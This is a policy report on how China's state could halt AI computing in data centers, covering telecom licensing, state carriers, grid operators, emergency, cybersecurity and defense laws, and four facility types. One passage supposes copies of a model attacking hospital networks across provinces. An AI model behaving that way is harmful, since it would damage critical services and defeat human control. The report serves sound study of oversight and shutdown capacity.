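# China's licensing and state control of cloud and data-center operators

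## What a halt order in China would have to reach

The Chinese state has several ways to control the country's data centers, the buildings full of servers on which websites, banks and artificial-intelligence (AI) systems run. Companies need a telecom licence to sell data-center or cloud services. The central government owns the three large telecom carriers (China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom), which are also major data-center operators. Planners in Beijing steer new sites towards eight national hubs, and state-owned companies run the electricity grid. AI developers depend on this infrastructure because training and running large models takes a great deal of compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips in these buildings.

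A government that controls data centers can in principle shut down the AI running in them. Whether China's government could do so quickly and completely depends on whom it would have to contact and what those people would have to do. A halt order is a government order to stop some or all computing at a facility or by an operator. It could be as narrow as ending one company's training run or as wide as closing every AI facility in the country.

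### What there is to stop

A data center consists of racks (cabinets that hold servers) and their power supply, cooling and network lines. Some companies build a data center only for their own computing, which is called a self-use data center. Others rent, through either colocation or a cloud service. In colocation, customers put their own servers in a landlord's building, and the landlord supplies electricity, cooling and a network connection. In a cloud service, the provider also owns the servers, and customers rent processing time over the network, often without knowing which building the servers are in. In a halt, a colocation landlord can cut power to a customer's racks but normally cannot log in to the machines, while a cloud provider can suspend the customer's account remotely.

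A training cluster is a large group of AI chips, joined by fast links, that work together on one model for weeks or months. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer users, is easier to split among small sites. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, says in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that pre-training a large foundation model takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips. A center with about a tenth of that computing capacity is enough for inference, or for training models with tens of billions of parameters or fewer.

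China had 52 centers with more than 10,000 AI chips each in 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An order aimed only at the largest training runs would therefore start with few enough sites to contact individually. An order to stop all AI computing would have to reach hundreds of smaller sites, and computing is shifting toward them as inference grows. The same article cites a forecast by a Chinese state research center that inference will take up 85% of the country's AI capacity by 2030.

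### Four ways to stop a data center

Cutting the electricity to a data center is a blunt measure that stops everything in the building, whoever owns the servers. It doesn't work immediately, because batteries and diesel generators keep the site running through a grid failure, and someone has to shut those down as well. Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues (2026) report for the consultancy Rystad Energy, in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, that Chinese operators rely mainly on grid power. Some sites, however, have supplies of their own. China Mobile's microgrid at Qaidam pairs rooftop solar with a 300-megawatt-hour battery, which could run for four hours at its full output of 75 megawatts. More such sites are likely, because in May 2026 two government departments issued a policy that lets wind and solar plants supply groups of users over dedicated lines, with computing facilities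 among the favoured customers, as 陈 (2026) reported in *算力用电创新高 多地加码新能源,绿电直连新政开启消纳新模式*.

Carriers can disconnect a data center's fibre lines, which would cut users off from a chatbot within minutes. But a training run whose data is already on local disks could continue as long as technicians stayed to look after it.

The operator's control software allows a more precise halt. Every large cluster has a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs, and an administrator can use it to end one job, or all of one customer's jobs, without stopping other jobs. This method is quick, does not damage the hardware, and is easy to reverse. It requires a cooperative operator or an official who has taken over the operator's accounts.

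On site, technicians can power down racks by hand, and inspectors can count chips, seal rooms and stay to make sure nobody turns the machines back on.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, note that authorities must know where the chips are before they can inspect them or shut them off. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that favours such halts. They see no technological hurdle to inspecting data centers or controlling whole facilities, but they give a low readiness rating to software that would monitor or restrict particular AI jobs. Stopping everything in a data center is therefore easier than stopping only the forbidden work. They judge that shutting down an AI system that stays inside data centers is technically fairly simple. China's licences, ownership and planning bear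 on a separate question, whether the people running the data centers would obey a halt order.

### How large the system is

The broadest official measure is the number of racks. Operators had more than 13.73 million standard racks in service at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration's annual report, summarised in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Rack counts measure room and power supply, not chips, and many racks are empty. Officials put the utilization of computing facilities at 71.4% in mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). Utilization is usually defined as racks in use divided by all racks, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *名词解释*, a glossary of official terms.

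Selvaraju and colleagues count 32 GW of power capacity in these buildings at the end of 2025 and expect 40 GW by the end of 2026, with AI and other high-performance computing taking 39% of the 2026 total, or between 15 and 16 GW. Their count is close to the official one of 13.73 million standard racks, which comes to about 34 GW at the 2.5 kW per rack that Chinese statistics conventionally assume.

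The government prefers to measure AI computing capacity in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of calculations a second. In October 2026 Xie Cun, who heads the industry ministry's communications bureau, gave the newest total: 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, up 146% in a year, according to 周 and 赵 (2026) in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. The ministry's figure for the end of June was 2,185, while the planning ministry gave more than 2,450 for the end of July, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*. Together these figures would imply a rise of about 265 in July and only about 140 over the next two months. Different counting methods at the two ministries are a likelier explanation than a sudden slowdown in construction. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur projected 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, a rise of 87.9%, according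 to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That implies about 1,370 for 2025, below the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590.

Independent researchers instead count chips and convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI processor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Roughly 1 million of these are in other countries, where Chinese companies use them remotely, which leaves about 1.8 million inside China. The government's total for the end of 2025 would equal about 1.6 million H100s if its EFLOPS figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 manages about a thousandth of an EFLOPS. The two methods may therefore agree better than they first appear to, but the ministry's announcements, as Xinhua carried them, don't specify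 the number format, and the match could be luck.

Estimates of China's share of world compute differ because they count different chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk gives about an eighth. Epoch AI counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers own, and leaves out smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes both, along with the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers. The broader count is the relevant one for a halt order, but not all of the chips in it are within reach of Chinese police. They could reach a smuggled processor in Shenzhen, even if it appears in no inventory, but not one legally rented in Malaysia.

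Estimates of electricity use vary most. China's National Energy Administration says computing centers consumed 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 1.6% of national demand (廖, *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, 2026). The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, puts the figure at 74.4 billion (E&E News, *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*). The administration's monthly statistics do not match its annual total either. Its category for internet data services came to 49.4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026 (SMM, *China's charging services power consumption jumps 56.9%*, 2026) and 9.9 billion in July (China Daily, *Power use up in EV charging sector*, 2026). At that pace a full year would fall well short of 170 billion, although the sector is growing by 40% or more. The monthly category probably omits data centers whose owners are classified under another industry,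 so an official who used it as a list of sites to switch off would miss many of them.

### Who would get the call

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecom, data-center and cloud businesses. Its branch in each province, the communications administration, issues provincial licences and carries out most inspections. The shortest route for an order to halt a single commercial site is probably from MIIT to that branch and then to the operator's manager.

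The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, steers large projects and energy use. The National Data Administration, which works under it, compiles the yearly figures. It reported that a national platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's summary, which is one of the few official indications of how many sites Beijing can identify. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data security and generative AI services, and deals with services more than the hardware they run on. By the end of 2025, it and its local offices had 748 generative AI services on file. Taking one of them offline would leave the chips behind it running and available for other work.

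The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission holds the government's stakes in central state companies, including the carriers. According to the draft report *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, the commission influences those companies as a shareholder rather than as a regulator. It can pressure a company's chairman without citing a telecom rule.

Two companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run the long-distance lines, while provincial grid companies and city supply firms deliver the power, according to the rating agency Dagong Credit. So the person who can cut the power works for a city utility. These firms also know a good deal about how much electricity each customer uses. Figures published in May 2026 covered the consumption of 307 data centers in Guangdong, with a breakdown by district for Shenzhen.

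Local governments carry out central rules, and Jernite and colleagues stress that national law overrides any local rule that conflicts with it. But local governments also have money at stake. CAICT says the AI centers that most need to become more useful are those that local governments or state investment vehicles built. A city asked to close its own half-paid-for center would have to enforce an order that costs it money.

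No single agency commands all of these bodies. MIIT needed the central cyberspace office as a joint issuer even for a plan to build compute, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. A nationwide halt would almost certainly have to come from the State Council (China's cabinet) or the Party leadership above it.

### Four test facilities

How far any of these bodies can reach depends on the site, and four cases cover most of the range.

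Facility (a) is a hall that a state carrier runs. China Mobile, for example, is building gigawatt-scale parks and has more than 7 GW of AI data centers under contract, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

Facility (b) is a commercial cloud or colocation site where an AI company is the tenant. The operator 21Vianet is developing sites in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. Selvaraju and colleagues count around 10 GW of projects that 21Vianet, Huawei and ByteDance have together secured there. An official could call the operator or the tenant, and might need both.

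Facility (c) is a data center that an AI company built and runs for its own use. It is hard for outsiders to identify data centers used only by their owners. Huawei built its largest data center, in Guizhou (AFP, in The Standard), but it also sells cloud services, as does ByteDance. One campus can hold a rented hall next to a private one.

Facility (d) is capacity that a Chinese company rents abroad, such as the cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ChinaTalk links to ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. Beijing cannot cut the power or send inspectors there, so a halt order would have to go through the Chinese customer, whose managers and bank accounts are mostly in China.

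| Facility | Power | Network | Control software | Staff on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) State carrier's hall | City grid company | The carrier itself | The carrier, or a tenant with its own servers | The carrier |
| (b) Rented cloud or colocation site | City grid company | Carriers | The cloud provider, or the tenant in colocation | The landlord |
| (c) Self-use data center | City grid company, sometimes the owner's own supply | Carriers | The AI company | The AI company |
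| (d) Capacity abroad | Foreign utility | Foreign carriers, plus Chinese carriers on the link home | Foreign provider; the Chinese customer for its own jobs | Foreign provider |

Several kinds of evidence help show whether the people in those cells would act on an order, and how fast. Legal texts show what an agency may demand. Ownership and planning records show who can replace a manager or read a meter, and contracts between foreign cloud companies and their Chinese partners show who holds the controls at particular sites. Enforcement files, the power cuts since 2021 and the crackdown on technology companies of 2020 to 2022 show what officials did when they wanted something stopped, though it was seldom anything like an AI cluster. Estimates of hidden and offshore chips give rough bounds on what an order would miss, and court records indicate whether an operator could get one reversed.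 The powers of democratic governments serve as a comparison. No nationwide halt of AI computing in China is on the public record, so any conclusion about how one would go has to be inferred from texts, structures and partial precedents.

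## The licence rules for data centers and clouds

Data-center and cloud companies need a telecom licence because Chinese law treats renting out servers as a telecom business. Three documents set the terms for granting and revoking it.

The highest-ranking rule is the Telecommunications Regulations, which the State Council issued in 2000 and revised in 2014 and 2016. Under Article 7, nobody may run a telecom business without a licence from MIIT or a communications administration. Article 8 leaves the definition of each business to a catalogue that MIIT can adjust and republish. The short list printed with the regulations includes email, voicemail and fax but not data centers, which appear in MIIT's longer catalogue. The 2015 edition of that catalogue, in force since March 2016, added cloud computing to the data-center category, as Huang explained in *China Makes Updates to Catalog of Telecommunication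 Business* (2016). MIIT thus brought clouds under licensing by revising its catalogue, and it could probably do the same with new computing services.

The third document, MIIT's *Administrative Measures for the Licensing of Telecommunications Business* (2017), covers applications, inspections, renewal and penalties. Lawyers still work from the older texts. For example, a 2026 guide to cloud licensing on the legal-news site Mondaq treats the 2015 catalogue as current, with no separate licence for "cloud". Officials look at what a service does, not what it is called.

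### Which businesses need a licence

The catalogue lists data-center services under the code B11. The definition, quoted in *What is China's B11 (IDC) License and Who Needs One?* (Sabio, 2025), covers housing, maintaining and managing customers' servers in a machine room, and renting out servers, databases, storage space and communication lines. B11 includes "internet resource collaboration services", the legal name for most cloud computing. These services provide data storage and environments for developing, deploying and running software over a network, on demand. Sabio writes for AppInChina, a company that sells help with licence applications.

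The codes next to B11 in the catalogue, which AppInChina (2015) has translated, cover products that cloud companies often sell alongside computing.

| What a company sells | Licence it needs |
|---|---|
| Building space with power, cooling and security | None (property leasing) |
| Racks, servers, storage or bandwidth in a data center | B11 |
| Virtual machines, processing time, development platforms | B11, including the cloud category |
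| Storage of web content close to its users | B12, content delivery |
| Private links between a company's sites inside China | B13, domestic virtual private network |
| Connection to the internet | B14, internet access |
| Software used online | Depends on its function: B25 (information services) or B11 |

A provider that combines these products needs the licence for each. Sources disagree about which licence online software needs. Huang expected in 2016 that most of it would fall under B11, because the software stores customers' data, while the Mondaq guide treats B25 as the starting point. A public chatbot may also need a filing under the generative AI rules, which are separate from the telecom licence.

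Gong and Luo write in *Navigating Regulatory Regime of Data Centres in China (I)* that a company that only leases out property (the top row of the table) needs no B11 licence, even if the lease includes power supply, refrigeration and fire protection. It needs one as soon as it rents out racks or servers. In a halt, the people who control a building's electricity and cooling may therefore work for a company that has no telecom licence for the state to revoke.

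A company whose business covers one province applies for its licence to that province's communications administration, and a company that covers two or more applies to MIIT for a cross-regional licence. The big cloud providers therefore answer to the ministry, but provincial officials still inspect their local operations and report the results to Beijing under Article 39 of the 2017 measures. The licence also shows whether its holder may sell cloud services. According to Chen, Dong and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, officials add a note in brackets if the permission covers only cloud services or excludes them. A B11 entry without a note usually covers both data-center and cloud services.

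### From application to renewal

Under the basic conditions in Article 6 of the measures, the applicant must be a company with suitable staff, premises and technical plans. It must have registered capital of at least 1 million yuan to operate in one province, or 10 million yuan to operate in several. Neither the company nor its main investors and managers may be on MIIT's list of dishonest operators.

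The practical requirements are more demanding. Sabio lists a machine room of at least 300 square metres, power from two different substations, batteries that last at least 30 minutes, backup generators and ten technical staff, though details vary by province. The backup equipment required for a licence is the same equipment that keeps a site running through a power cut.

Before applying, the company must also build four computer systems and pass tests by agencies that MIIT designates. One system handles the registration of websites, internet addresses and domain names, another tracks the connections that customers use, and the other two monitor information security and the safe running of the machine room. Article 24 of the measures also requires companies that connect customers to the internet to link their management systems to those of the communications administration and report regularly.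 Officials can use such records to find out which customer is behind a website. Sabio's description does not suggest that the records would show how many AI chips a customer uses or what it is training.

The issuing office has 60 days to decide once it has a complete application. Sabio estimates that the process actually takes 60 to 90 business days, and up to six months in complex cases. The applicant cannot sell anything while it waits.

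A licence lasts five years. In the first quarter of each year, the holder must report on its business, network construction, staff changes, service quality and security measures (Article 35). The report must also include any "other information" the issuing office asks for, so MIIT could probably request an inventory of AI chips without changing the rules. A company that misses both the deadline and the extension goes on a public list of poor performers. Officials also carry out random checks on paper, on site or by monitoring the network. Under Article 40, these checks must not obstruct normal business, so an inspector who used a visit to stop a training run would breach the measures.

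To renew, the holder must apply 90 days before the licence expires. If it doesn't, the licence lapses.

### Sanctions, from a correction order to revocation

Enforcement usually starts with an order from MIIT or the communications administration to correct the violation. Neither the regulations nor the measures specify how many days a company has to comply. For breaches of the measures, such as refusing an inspection or failing to connect the reporting system, officials also issue a warning and may impose a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan (Article 48), a trivial amount for any company with an AI cluster.

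The small fine limits MIIT's power to attach conditions to licences. Article 13 lets the issuing office add special requirements to a licence, and in principle it could require every B11 licence holder to stop computing when ordered to. But a company that refused would breach its licence terms, and Article 48 would again apply. Unless another law carried a heavier penalty, the company would be fined at most 30,000 yuan.

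Under Article 69 of the regulations, if a company operates without a licence or beyond what its licence covers, officials confiscate the illegal income and add a fine of three to five times that amount. If the illegal income is below 50,000 yuan, or there is none, the fine is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. In serious cases, officials can order the company to suspend business until it has corrected the violation. The regulations set no minimum or maximum length for a suspension.

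Article 77 allows a licence to be revoked only for serious cases of conduct banned in Articles 56 to 58, and only the office that issued the licence can revoke it. Article 56 covers prohibited content, including content that endangers national security. Article 57 covers damage to networks and data, theft of information, viruses, and "other acts" that endanger network and information security. Article 58 covers market offences such as running unauthorised international services or forging phone cards. None of these articles lists training a large AI model. A ministry that wanted to revoke a licence over an AI project would have to rely on a different statute or stretch the clause on "other acts", which is broad enough to leave plenty of room for that.

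Officials can also withdraw a licence that they should not have granted, for example because the applicant did not meet the conditions. Either the issuing office or the authority above it can do this, so MIIT can withdraw a provincial licence directly (Article 32 of the measures). A flaw in an old application would give the ministry a second way to act against the operator.

When officials revoke a company's licence, they immediately add the company and its main managers to the list of dishonest operators. The company and managers stay on the list for at least three years, during which no company can get a telecom licence with any of those managers in a senior post. For the managers, this ban may be a stronger reason to obey than any fine. Officials also notify the carriers of every penalty.

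### When a company's own cluster becomes a telecom business

All of these sanctions apply only if the company runs a telecom business, and a self-use data center generally does not count as one. For example, according to the Mondaq guide, the owner of an AI training platform usually needs no licence if it keeps the platform for its own use and rents out no servers, storage or computing power. Using the platform within a corporate group does not automatically require a licence either.

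For example, a company in Hangzhou that owns 2,000 AI chips and trains its own models on them doesn't need a B11 licence. It submits no annual report on the cluster to MIIT and takes none of the technical tests. If it releases a chatbot, it may need a B25 licence and an AI filing, but both concern the service that users see, not the machines.

Suppose the company finishes a training run, leaving a quarter of its chips idle, and agrees to rent them to a start-up for a monthly fee. The cluster is now a data-center business, because the company is selling computing to an outsider on a continuing basis. The annex to MIIT's 2025 circular on customer data leaves little doubt about this, since it classifies model training and the scheduling of computing power for customers as data-center services.

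The company should therefore have applied for a licence first. It would need a provincial licence to do business only in Zhejiang, or a cross-regional one to operate in other provinces too. It would also have to build the four systems, pass the tests and wait at least a couple of months. If it rents out the chips without a licence and earns 2 million yuan, officials can confiscate that sum and fine it a further 6 to 10 million. They can also order it to suspend business if they consider the case serious.

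Nothing in the B11 rules would then stop the company from using the rented chips for its own models again, because the violation ends when the sales end. If the company gets a licence and later loses it, its cluster likewise goes back to being a self-use data center.

The rules also give companies some reason to avoid business that requires a licence. A licence allows a company to earn rental income, which a rich AI developer may not need, but it also brings inspections, reporting and monitoring systems. Developers with the most computing of their own can most easily do without the licence.

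A contractor that builds a private cluster on a customer's premises and then hands over control has probably sold a project, not a cloud service, according to the Mondaq guide. A reseller that merely acts as an agent for a licensed cloud provider usually faces little risk. But if it sells capacity under its own name, opens the accounts, promises a level of service and sends the bills, officials may treat it as an operator even though another company owns the machines. The company with the customer's contract and the company with the machines can therefore be two different firms, and a halt order may have to go to both.

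### Wider supervision since 2016

MIIT has tried several times to adapt its supervision to cloud computing. In November 2016 it published a draft notice on the cloud market, described in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Cloud computing in China* (2016). The draft would have required cloud providers to report their technical partners to the authorities in writing. It would have barred partners from signing contracts with users, and providers from selling services under a partner's brand. Platforms would have had to be inside China and connect abroad only through MIIT-approved gateways. Together, the rules would have put one identifiable Chinese licence holder behind every cloud service, giving officials a company they could order to halt it.

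The draft does not appear to have become a separate binding rule. The consultation closed on 24 December 2016, and the Mondaq guide, written almost ten years later, does not list it among the rules that apply to clouds. But the 2017 measures contain some of its substance. Article 20 bars carriers from giving network access, or other resources for a telecom business, to anyone without a licence, and Article 24 puts a similar duty on licensed companies that sell internet access.

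In January 2025, MIIT told operators in its *Circular on Strengthening the Protection of the Security of Customer Data* (2025) to state in their contracts who is responsible for protecting data, and to classify customers by type and by the protection they need. The circular also covers datasets that customers use for training. According to LexisNexis' *MIIT to Enhance Customer Data Security Protection of Internet Data Center* (2025), operators should be able to monitor storage and computing resources, detect abnormal use quickly and reallocate resources as needed.

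An operator that does this properly will know which customer is using an unusual amount of computing and will be able to take some of it away. It could also use these abilities to carry out an order to halt a single customer's computing. But MIIT asked for them to keep services secure and available, and LexisNexis's summary mentions no duty to pass the usage data to the ministry. The circular's annex lists power failure among the risks to customers' data that operators must guard against, so an official who enforced a halt by cutting the electricity would create one of those risks.

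In February 2026 the ministry issued a notice setting up a system of regional and industry hubs for sharing computing power. Companies that run the hubs must now have the relevant telecom licence, but public institutions are exempt, according to etnet's *工信部：建設國家算力互聯互通節點，構建國家算力體系* (2026).

Then on 4 December MIIT issued a notice on billing in the data-center business. It calls for better compliance in charging for cloud and computing services, and for better billing systems, as National Business Daily reported in *工信部：规范互联网数据中心业务计费管理工作* (2026). Its stated aims are to support the industry's healthy growth and protect users. But accurate billing also records how much computing each customer used and when. If inspectors could read those records, they could identify the largest users without knowing anything about AI. None of this applies to self-use clusters, whose owners send no bills.

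### Whether a licence works as an off switch

Under the written rules, revocation ends a company's right to sell. Article 34 of the measures requires the issuing office to announce the decision and the company to return its licence and wind up its dealings with customers. Neither text requires the company to switch off its servers. Sabio lists the forced shutdown of data-center facilities among the penalties for unlicensed operation, but the regulations provide only for suspending business. The difference between suspending business and shutting down facilities may be small for a colocation site or cloud platform, since most of its computing is for customers. Even there, winding up means helping customers move, so a training job could continue with another provider.

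Going from the first finding to an enforced closure would probably take months if officials followed every step. Neither text sets a deadline for a revocation, and the Administrative Penalty Law, China's general statute on sanctions, lets the company demand a hearing first. The rules for a voluntary exit show how much time MIIT normally allows for customers to leave. A company that wants to give up its licence early must first deal with its customers. The ministry then publishes the request for 30 days and takes up to 60 more to decide. If a company ignores a penalty and does not appeal, officials must wait until the appeal period ends and then ask a court to enforce the penalty (Article 49).

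Cutting off network access is a quicker way to stop an operator. Carriers are not allowed to connect an unlicensed operator, so they should cut off a company once it has lost its licence. Licensed access providers must also suspend or end service to illegal websites when officials tell them to. This is the closest the measures come to a halt order, but it applies to websites, not to training runs. Carriers have reason to be careful, because under Articles 37 and 69 of the regulations, a company that interrupts access without approval risks the same scale of fines as an unlicensed operator. A call from MIIT would presumably count as approval, though a cautious manager might ask for it in writing.

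The better argument for the licence as an off switch is that the threat of losing it would usually be enough. A commercial data-center company that lost its B11 licence would lose its business, and its managers would have trouble finding another job in the industry. The company therefore has a strong reason to agree within the hour when the ministry asks it to suspend a customer, whatever the regulations say about procedure. The rules alone give officials a lot of bargaining power, though how they have treated unlicensed firms has to be judged from the enforcement record.

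That power depends on how believable the threat is. It is greatest over facility (b), the rented cloud or colocation site, especially where the landlord is a mid-sized firm whose customers could go elsewhere. A cloud platform that hosts banks and government offices is harder to threaten, because closing it would hurt the people the ministry is supposed to protect. The threat is also weak at facility (a), because it is hard to imagine the ministry revoking a state carrier's licence over one hall, and Beijing has more direct ways to instruct a carrier. At a colocation site, the threat works only on the landlord, since the AI company that owns the servers may have no B11 licence of its own.

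Facility (c), the self-use data center, has no B11 licence to revoke. If its owner holds other telecom licences, for a chatbot or a separate cloud business, MIIT could threaten those. Companies like ByteDance and Huawei, which have both, would have a lot to lose, but a research company that trains models for its own use and sells nothing online would not. Facility (d), in Johor, is outside the system because the regulations apply to telecom activity within mainland China, and the foreign landlord has no Chinese licence for the site.

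## Emergency and AI laws that could authorize a halt

The licence rules let officials punish companies that sell computing, but they don't let anyone order the machines to stop. No other published Chinese law or regulation appears to grant that power expressly, though several laws written for disasters, riots, cyberattacks and war contain clauses broad enough to cover a data center. Most of them apply to whoever owns the equipment, so they also reach a company that trains models only for itself.

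| Legal basis | Trigger | Who decides | Permitted measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 57 | A cybersecurity incident | Not named | Require operators to remove the danger |
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 58 | A significant security risk or an incident | Provincial departments or higher | Summon managers and require corrections |
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 60 | A threat to national security and public order, or a major incident | State Council | Restrict network communications in a region |
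| Emergency Response Law, Art. 73 | A natural disaster, accident or public health emergency | The government leading the response | Ban the use of equipment, suspend business activity |
| Emergency Response Law, Art. 74 | A public security incident, such as a riot | The government handling it | Control equipment and electricity in an area |
| National Security Law | A state of emergency, war or mobilization | National legislature or State Council | Special measures that limit rights |
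| National Defense Mobilization Law | A threat to sovereignty or security | Legislature's standing committee, or State Council and military leadership if urgent | Requisition property, control networks and energy |
| Generative AI measures, Art. 21 | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | The competent departments | Suspend the service |

### Network restrictions and cybersecurity incidents

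Under Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law, as translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the State Council may order or approve temporary measures "such as restrictions on network communications" in specified regions. It may do so to safeguard national security and public order, or to deal with a major sudden incident. The Chinese sentence joins these two grounds with only a comma, so a strict reader could require both. The clause was Article 58 until amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, and older commentaries still cite it by that number. The legislature's standing committee passed the amendments on 28 October 2025, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*.

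This power has a clear decision-maker and does not require a violation. But it is poorly suited to halting AI computing, because a training run can continue without the network. The words "such as" might allow other measures, but the clause is about areas, and cutting off a whole area would also disconnect its hospitals and banks.

Articles 57 and 58 are less drastic and probably more useful. Under Article 57, when a cybersecurity incident occurs, network operators "shall be required" to take technical and other necessary measures to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading. The article does not specify which body imposes the requirement. The law defines network operators as the owners and managers of networks as well as service providers, which includes a company with a private AI cluster. If a model running there were breaking into other companies' systems, switching it off would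 clearly be a necessary measure.

Under Article 58, a "relatively significant" security risk is enough for departments at provincial level or above to summon the head of the company, who must make the changes they demand. A telecom or cyberspace official could use such a meeting to ask for a pause in computing before any damage occurs. But the risk must be to a network's security, so the article is an awkward basis for stopping a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

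Under Article 61, an operator that fails to take remedial steps in an incident and then refuses to correct the failure is fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The maximum fine is 10 million yuan, for exceptionally severe consequences such as the loss of a critical system's main functions. Both fines exceed the 30,000 yuan fine for defying a licence condition, but a large AI developer could still afford them.

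Legislators did not use the 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law to add a power over AI computing. The new article on AI, Article 20, promotes research and the building of infrastructure, including computing power, according to the law firm Linklaters. It also mentions risk monitoring and assessment. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* describes higher penalties and wider reach abroad, but no change in what network operators must do.

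### The Emergency Response Law

China's general emergency statute comes closest to authorizing a halt. The *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2024) covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents that occur suddenly and cause, or may cause, serious social harm. It doesn't list AI, but Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law applies the statute to emergencies that result from cybersecurity incidents.

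Article 73 of the law's full Chinese text lets the government leading the response to an accident ban or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, close premises, and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. An order to power down an AI cluster would easily fit this wording. If officials instead classify the event as a public security incident, Article 74 lets them control equipment, facilities and the electricity supply within a specified area. Officials might disagree about which category applies, but either one gives them a way to stop a data center.

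Timing is the harder problem, since both articles apply once an emergency has occurred. For foreseeable threats, the law has color-coded alerts. At the two highest levels, Article 67 lets local governments close or restrict places vulnerable to harm, but it does not mention banning equipment. A government that wanted to stop a training run because of what the finished model might do would have to rely on a catch-all clause covering precautions set out in other laws and rules. It could also argue that losing control of a model is already an accident, even if nobody has been hurt.

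The law requires the county where an emergency happens to respond first, acting immediately and reporting upwards. When an emergency crosses administrative boundaries, responsibility passes to the government above all the regions involved. Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model in Ulanqab, and copies of it begin attacking hospital networks in several provinces. Officials in the county with the data center may notice nothing unusual, while those in the affected areas have no authority over the machines. Responsibility would pass to the State Council, which may set up a national command under Articles 19 and 20. The command's orders carry the same force as the State Council's own, so it could then instruct every province, the grid companies and the operators at once.

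Other provisions would help the government carry out a halt. Officials may demand any information they need for the response (Article 83), which could include the location of chips and the names of customers. Even a self-use data center that files no annual telecom report would have to answer. Under Article 12, governments at county level and above may also requisition equipment and premises, with fair compensation. The clause is meant for property that will be used in the response, so taking over a cluster to leave it idle would stretch it. Still, an official in charge of the building would control its staff and power supply.

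Companies at the scene have to obey emergency orders. A company that refuses first receives an order to comply, and faces administrative penalties if the consequences are serious. It may also face police or criminal sanctions. If a company's failure to remove a known hazard leads to a fairly serious emergency, the local government can order it to stop operating and fine it up to 1 million yuan (Article 96). The government can use this power to close a private cluster, but only after the damage has occurred.

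Two general rules favor a limited halt. Under Article 10, officials choosing between measures should pick the one that least harms the rights of companies and individuals, which suggests suspending one customer's jobs before cutting power to the building. Article 86 requires the government to end emergency measures once it has controlled the threat, so a long-term ban on large training runs would need a different legal basis.

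The Emergency Response Law covers data centers in China whether they are run by state carriers, rented, or built for a company's own use. It gives Beijing no power over computing clusters that Chinese companies rent in Johor, Malaysia. For emergencies outside China, Article 104 puts the foreign ministry in charge of responding to harm suffered by Chinese citizens and companies.

### War and national security crises

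The stronger powers have a much higher threshold. The National Security Law of 2015 covers two levels of crisis. In a major incident, central departments and local governments follow the direction of the Party's national security leadership, activate emergency plans and take control measures "according to law", which means relying on the statutes above. In an especially major incident, the national legislature, its standing committee or the State Council can declare a state of emergency within their constitutional powers. Officials may then take special measures that restrict rights or impose new duties. The law does not list these measures, so they could include a halt order or many other actions.

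Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law contains a matching provision for cases where ordinary emergency measures are not enough. China could therefore invoke the most extreme powers without a war, but declaring a national state of emergency to stop a few dozen AI sites would be disproportionate unless the danger was already obvious to everyone.

The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets governments requisition civilian equipment and facilities when reserves can't meet defense needs, once the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress has decided on general or partial mobilization. The state may also take control of telecommunications, information networks and energy supply. If a direct threat to the country demands immediate action, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary mobilization measures before the committee decides, reporting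 to it at the same time.

In a war over Taiwan, for example, these clauses would give the state an undisputed claim on the country's AI chips, which it would most likely want to use. The law's purpose is to supply national defense, and requisition would move computing from commercial customers to the military without reducing the total amount in use. The law is therefore an unlikely legal basis for a safety halt.

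### AI rules that stop services

China's AI regulations contain express suspension powers that apply to services. CAC and six other departments issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), providers of models that can influence public opinion must register the models and pass a security assessment before release. The requirements mostly concern content, discrimination, users' rights and reliability.

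Under Article 21 of the measures, the competent departments apply the penalties in existing laws. Where those laws provide none, the departments can issue a warning or public criticism and order a correction by a deadline. If the provider refuses to make the correction, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Article 14 also requires the provider itself to stop generating illegal content when it finds any, and to restrict or cut off users who break the law with its product.

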